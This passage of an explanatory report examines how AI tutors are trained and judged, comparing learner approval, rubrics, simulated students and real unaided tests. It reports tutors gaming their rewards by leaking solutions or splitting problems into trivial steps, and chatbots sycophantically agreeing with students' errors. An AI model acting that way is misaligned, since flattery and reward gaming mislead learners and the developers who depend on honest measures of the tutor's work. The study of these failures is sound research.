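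The experiment probably exaggerates the harm from ordinary sycophancy. An ordinary chatbot doesn't receive a list of the student's misconceptions, so it would correct fewer of them than the low-sycophancy version did. The researchers also encouraged students to begin with their own theories about what was wrong, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more mistakes to agree with than if students had just asked "What's wrong with this code?"

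### What training on approval improves

Developers still have reason to consider what users like. Bo and colleagues credit training on user satisfaction with making modern chatbots much more capable. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which training on human preferences made models more helpful but somewhat less factually accurate.

Approval can also favor accuracy, as it did on most questions in Shapira and colleagues' experiments. It is an even better guide when raters know how things turned out, as they did in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment.

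OpenAI still thinks thumbs ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In a tutor, it might point to a wrong formula, a confusing explanation or an irrelevant hint. A developer can look into these complaints and fix the faults without training the tutor to maximize thumbs-up ratings.

### The step that rests on inference

| Study | How the model changed | Who judged it | What else the researchers measured |
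|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training partly on thumbs ratings | ChatGPT users | No published figures |
| Wen and colleagues | Training on predicted approval or simple tests | Paid evaluators | Correctness and accepted errors |
| Williams and colleagues | Training on thumbs ratings | Simulated users | Harmful behavior |
| Cheng and colleagues | Instructions | People seeking advice | Judgments about a conflict |
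| Ibrahim and colleagues | Training on warmer replies | People who rated warmth | Factual errors |
| Bo and colleagues | Instructions | Students | Debugging and beliefs about the program |

None of these studies trained a tutor on learners' trust and then tested the learners without the tutor's help. Three trained models on approval but did not measure learning. The only study with students made its chatbot sycophantic through instructions rather than training.

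There is good evidence that training on approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing, and that people seeking advice trust a model more when it takes their side. It is an inference that learners will reward a tutor for agreeing with their mistakes, and Bo's students did not clearly do so. It is also an inference that a tutor trained on that approval will lower their scores on a later test taken without its help. Bo's students repaired their programs less well with the sycophantic chatbot, but they took no test on a new program.

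## Training and judging tutors by what learners can do alone

To avoid the risks of training a tutor on learners' trust, developers could instead score its replies against a list of good teaching practices, reward it when a simulated student succeeds, or reward it when real students do well on tests they take without it. Testing real students comes closest to measuring learning, but it is also by far the slowest method.

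### Rubrics of good teaching

A rubric lists things that good tutors do, such as finding the student's mistake and holding back the answer. An expert or an LLM checks each reply against the list, and developers use the scores to compare or train tutors. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 77 evaluated teaching quality.

Rubrics have an advantage over trust ratings because an expert using one can see when a pleasant reply has done the student's work for them. But a rubric is still a proxy for learning, because a tutor can meet every criterion without the student learning anything.

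LLM judges also make mistakes. In *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026) describe the judges that Khan Academy uses to monitor Khanmigo. The judge for math errors misses 41 percent of faulty messages and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones. If 10 percent of messages were faulty, it would flag 10.4 percent of all messages, which is close to the true rate, but more than 40 percent of the flagged messages would be sound.

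Khan Academy corrects its totals for these error rates, which is reasonable for monitoring. The correction could fail if developers trained a tutor to avoid the judge's flags, because training might favor the kinds of mistakes the judge misses.

An AI judge may also favor replies like its own. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score math tutoring replies from 1 to 10. Its own replies averaged 9.4 and those of human tutors 7.0. When two student volunteers scored a small sample, the averages were much closer, at 8.1 and 7.4.

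### Predicting the student's next answer

Scarlatos and colleagues used the rubric for only half of their training signal. For each point in a set of math conversations, they collected several possible replies from human tutors and LLMs. A separate model then predicted how likely the student was to answer correctly after each reply. With the rubric score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each reply's total was

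0.5 × chance of a correct answer + 0.5 × rubric score

The researchers paired replies whose totals differed by more than 0.1, then trained a small model to make the better reply in each pair more likely. The predicted chance of a correct answer was 65 percent after the trained tutor's replies, compared with 49 percent after GPT-4o's and 45 percent after the human tutors'. The trained tutor's rubric score was about the same as GPT-4o's.

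The trained tutor achieved this mainly by asking easier questions. In one conversation, a student was confused about the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen. The human tutor pointed out that the strawberries cost money to buy and told the student to try again. The trained tutor asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?"

A student who is stuck may need a question like that. But the student's next answer in the conversation is given with the tutor's help, and a tutor can improve it by splitting every problem into steps so small that the student never has to plan a solution. The rubric should discourage this, though the researchers did not test whether any student could solve a problem alone afterward.

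### Simulated students

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained an AI tutor on whole simulated tutoring sessions. A small LLM acted as the student and discussed a math problem with the tutor for up to 16 turns. The simulated student then attempted the same problem several times, with the conversation still in view. LLM judges checked whether the tutor had leaked the answer or been unhelpful. The tutor's reward was the share of correct attempts, minus a penalty if any judge objected.

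| Tutor | Rise in the simulated student's success | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| Google's LearnLM 2.0, for comparison | 4.3 points | 0.9% |

Without a penalty for giving away the solution, training produced a tutor that did so nine times in ten. This is unsurprising, because the simulated student could use the tutoring conversation during its final test, and that conversation might contain the answer. The penalty largely stops the tutor from giving away solutions, but someone has to choose its size, and the simulation can't show which size would produce the tutor that teaches real students the most.

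Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, made the simulated test more like a real one. After the conversation, the student attempts a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story. It can still see its own messages, but the tutor's are hidden. The reward is based on

(success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

If the student solves 40 percent of such problems before tutoring and 70 percent after, the gain is 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5.

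A tutor trained on this reward still gave away solutions in 61 percent of conversations, even though the student could no longer see them when working alone. The student's gain was the same as with a tutor trained not to give them away. The researchers had to add a rule that replaced the reward with a penalty whenever a judge found that the tutor had handed over the solution or said something false.

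Real students who are told the solution may miss practice they needed, but the simulated student isn't affected this way because its underlying model never changes. It carries only the text of its own messages into the test, and it can write useful notes whether it worked out the method itself or the tutor explained it.

Training also made the tutor less likely to withdraw its help gradually and assign independent work, even though the reward was designed to measure what a student can do alone. Macina and colleagues attribute this to the reward covering only one problem, while the benefit of working independently comes later.

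Simulated students also don't behave much like real ones. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs the beginnings of real conversations between tutors and middle-school students, then compared the LLMs' next messages with what the students had written. When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1 with a prompt adapted from Dinucu-Jianu's study made the same error only 2.2 percent of the time. LLMs that had only been prompted to act like students also gave too many correct answers.

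Matching a particular student's error is a demanding test, since two real students might also make different mistakes. Models trained on real conversations were more realistic in most respects but still matched less than a tenth of the errors. A tutor trained on a simulated student that rarely makes typical mistakes gets little practice correcting them.

Better simulations may produce better tutors. In a chess experiment, *StudentSim* (2026) compared two tutors, one trained with a simulator that had been trained to behave like students and the other with GPT-5.4 acting as the student. People rated the first tutor more highly. This is encouraging, but the researchers again judged the tutors by ratings.

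### Testing real students

Developers could train a tutor by rewarding it for real students' scores on unaided tests, but this would take a lot of students' time. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues simulated eight conversations for each of 10,000 problems, or 80,000 conversations in a single pass. If each conversation and a short test took a real student 20 minutes, one pass would take about 27,000 hours. Testing real students is more practical for judging a tutor that developers have trained in some other way.

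Testing even one improvement can be a large project. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial mentioned earlier in which students took a handwritten exam without devices. It involved ten high schools in Taipei and a five-month Python course. All the students had the same chatbot, but for a random half, software estimated what each student knew from their code and conversations and used that estimate to choose the difficulty of each practice problem.

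The analysis includes 770 of the 1,047 students who took part. Those with adaptive practice scored 0.15 SD higher, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.02 to 0.28 SD. After five months, the researchers could be fairly confident that the software helped, but they could not tell whether the benefit was trivial or substantial.

Tests can also lead tutors to teach to the test. A tutor rewarded for students' scores on ten kinds of algebra question may drill students on those ten and neglect everything else. Developers can reduce this problem by using questions the tutor has never seen, as *StudentBench* did, and by including some that need the same ideas in a new setting.

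### LearnLM in British classrooms

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports the 165-student trial introduced in the first section. Students who got the first question in a short math unit wrong received help and then tried the question again. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to pre-written hints and 74 to live tutoring by chat. They then randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a human tutor or LearnLM, with a human tutor checking every message before the student saw it.

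| Outcome | Hints | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the original mistake | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered any later question in the unit correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question on the next topic correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the closest to a test of learning, because students had to answer a new question before getting any help with it. The first row shows a much larger advantage for tutoring over hints, but a student who has just discussed a multiple-choice answer can correct it without understanding much.

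LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The comparison also can't measure the effect of using LearnLM for months, because the same student could have LearnLM in one session and a human tutor in the next. Tutors said they picked up new ways of asking questions from LearnLM, and if they used these in their own sessions, the measured difference would be too small.

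The tutors approved 76.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages unchanged or with a tiny change, such as deleting an emoji. They found only five factual errors. About 44 percent of their edits changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience, and another 20 percent changed the tone.

These edits may have mattered to the result, since a frustrated student might have stopped trying. They also fit the simulation by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, in which LearnLM almost never leaked a solution but helped the student little. Both suggest that LearnLM sometimes held back too much, and a rubric that only rewards withholding answers would miss this.

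Student ratings added almost no information. Those who had tutoring rated its helpfulness 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for hints, but only 27 students answered the survey.

### Effective tutoring that felt easier

In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested an AI tutor without human supervision. They recruited 400 American adults online who could not write a simple equation for the fencing around a field. Participants practiced on three related problems, such as a yard with a ten-foot gate, and received one of four kinds of feedback:

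- the correct equation
- the correct equation with a standard explanation
- the same, plus an LLM's explanation of their particular mistake
- a conversation with an LLM tutor that asked guiding questions until they corrected the mistake themselves, or told them the answer after six replies

With the tutor's help, participants corrected 64 percent of their errors. On an unaided test right afterward, they scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher on harder versions of the practice problems than the two groups given explanations. They had no clear advantage on two other questions, one like the pretest and one that combined several skills.

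The evidence for the 0.24 SD difference is fairly weak (p = .048). Tutoring also took 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 for the explanations, so the other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more practice.

Tutored participants rated the experience 0.38 SD less draining and effortful than those who had explanations, and they were less frustrated. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because tutoring takes longer and demands more effort. Perhaps people mind effort less when it ends in success. In the Harvard physics course, by contrast, students rated active classes lower even though they learned more from them.

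Developers therefore shouldn't assume that effective tutoring has to be unpopular. Participants with the tutor also rated themselves 0.52 SD better prepared for questions about such equations. The rating covered such questions in general, but they did better only on the kinds of problem they had practiced, and not on the two kinds they hadn't. A developer who relied on the rating would have picked the right feedback but probably overestimated how much it taught.

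### How many learners a fair comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of a tutor teaches 0.2 SD more than the old one. The usual aim is an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size, while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of learners needed for each version is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in SDs, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. With d at 0.2, n is 15.68 / 0.04, or 392. The developer therefore needs about 400 learners per version, or 800 altogether.

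| Comparison | Learners per version |
|---|---|
| Difference of 0.5 SD | 63 |
| Difference of 0.2 SD | 392 |
| Same, adjusting for a pretest that correlates 0.7 with the final test | 200 |
| Same, without a pretest but assigning whole classes of 25 | 1,333 |
| Difference of 0.1 SD | 1,568 |

The row for whole classes assumes that differences between classes account for 10 percent of the variation in scores. Developers need to start with more learners than the table lists, because some will drop out or miss the final test.

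Most studies are much smaller. Chung and colleagues cite a review of ChatGPT experiments in which the typical group had about 35 learners. With groups that small, a difference must be at least 0.67 SD for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. That is about the median benefit of the older intelligent tutoring systems.

Detecting a tutor's effect often takes fewer people with ratings than with test scores, because the effect on ratings can be larger. In the experiment by Asher and colleagues, the tutor raised participants' ratings of their preparation by 0.52 SD and their scores by 0.24 SD. Detecting the difference in ratings takes about 58 people per group, and detecting the difference in scores takes about 272. Ratings are also available as soon as a session ends, and nobody has to write or mark a test. A team that changes its tutor every week will be tempted to use ratings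 even if it knows their faults.

### What trust ratings are still good for

Trust ratings and complaints can help developers find replies that are confusing, offensive or wrong. A student who calls a tutor "useless" may have found a broken diagram, and someone can check. In the LearnLM trial, one tutor said that the model's emojis seemed fake and that students noticed. Developers would take much longer to discover this from test scores.

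Khan Academy learned from interviews with students and teachers that Khanmigo felt too slow. According to Udeshi and colleagues, shortening one behind-the-scenes step cut the time to a full response by about a third, and students then sent slightly more messages. Khan Academy used the interviews to find and fix a real fault without training Khanmigo to earn better ratings.

Asking about trust can also help explain why students don't use a tutor. If many non-users think it makes constant mistakes, but an audit shows that it rarely does, the school could show them the results.

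Developers can use a similar audit to check calibration. If trust stays high when the tutor's error rate rises, students need a warning or, better, a more accurate tutor. Developers should also check which right and wrong answers students accept. If students accept too many wrong ones, the tutor could ask for a written reason first, as in the experiment by Tao and colleagues.

### A design with learning as the target

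Khan Academy already has much of a workable design. Its main measure for Khanmigo in exercises is how often students who have used the tutor get the next question right without its help. This measure can shift within a week or two of a change. Khan Academy also tracks response times, math errors, leaked answers and conversation length, but won't improve these in ways that worsen the main measure without a good reason.

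One experiment shows why it helps to rank the measures. Khan Academy cut back the guidance that a behind-the-scenes program gave to Khanmigo. Khanmigo then gave away 85.5 percent fewer answers before students' first attempts, and conversations became 7.7 percent longer. But students' messages showed 18 percent less active thinking, apparently because more students kept asking for the answer. Udeshi and colleagues list no significant change in success on the next question. A developer who looked only at leaked answers and conversation length would have seen improvement on both.

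The main measure leaves out students who ask for help again on the next question, so it can rise even when nobody has learned more. Suppose 60 of 100 students each have an 80 percent chance of solving the next question alone, and the other 40 each have a 40 percent chance. If all of them try alone, 64 percent succeed. If a new version of the tutor leads 20 of the weaker students to ask for help again, the success rate among the remaining 80 is 70 percent.

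To avoid this, a developer could switch the tutor off for an occasional question and score each version on all the students assigned to it, including those who never open the tutor. A version that teaches its users well but drives most students away would then rightly get a low score.

These quick checks need a slower test to back them up. Most of Khan Academy's experiments assign versions by conversation, so the same student may use both, and the experiments can't measure the effect of using one version for months. A developer could instead keep a random group of students on last term's version and give everyone a delayed test at the end of term that includes some unfamiliar kinds of problem. The effect of each weekly change may be far too small to detect, but 400 students per group might be enough to detect the combined effect of a term's changes. The people training the tutor shouldn't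 see the test questions in advance.

The developer can ask a random sample of students how much they trust the tutor, but should keep the answers out of the training reward and never require trust to rise before releasing a version.

| Trust | Unaided scores | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise | Release the new version and keep testing |
| Rises | Show no clear rise | Investigate before releasing it more widely |
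| Falls | Rise | Find out why, and release it if students keep using it |
| Rises or falls | Fall | Withdraw it |

A rise in trust without a rise in scores doesn't prove that anything is wrong. With 400 students per version, the 95 percent interval for the difference in scores extends about 0.14 standard deviations either way, so a useful improvement could look like no change. Trust may also have risen for a harmless reason, such as faster replies.

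Developers can start by investigating the likely causes of harm. They can compare how often the two versions give full solutions, then send both the same wrong answers, some written as if by an upset student, and count how often each version agrees. They should also check whether scores fell among students who often ask for answers, since an average can hide a drop in that group. If the only difference is that the new version replies faster, developers can keep it. If it agrees with more mistakes, they should fix that even if students like it.
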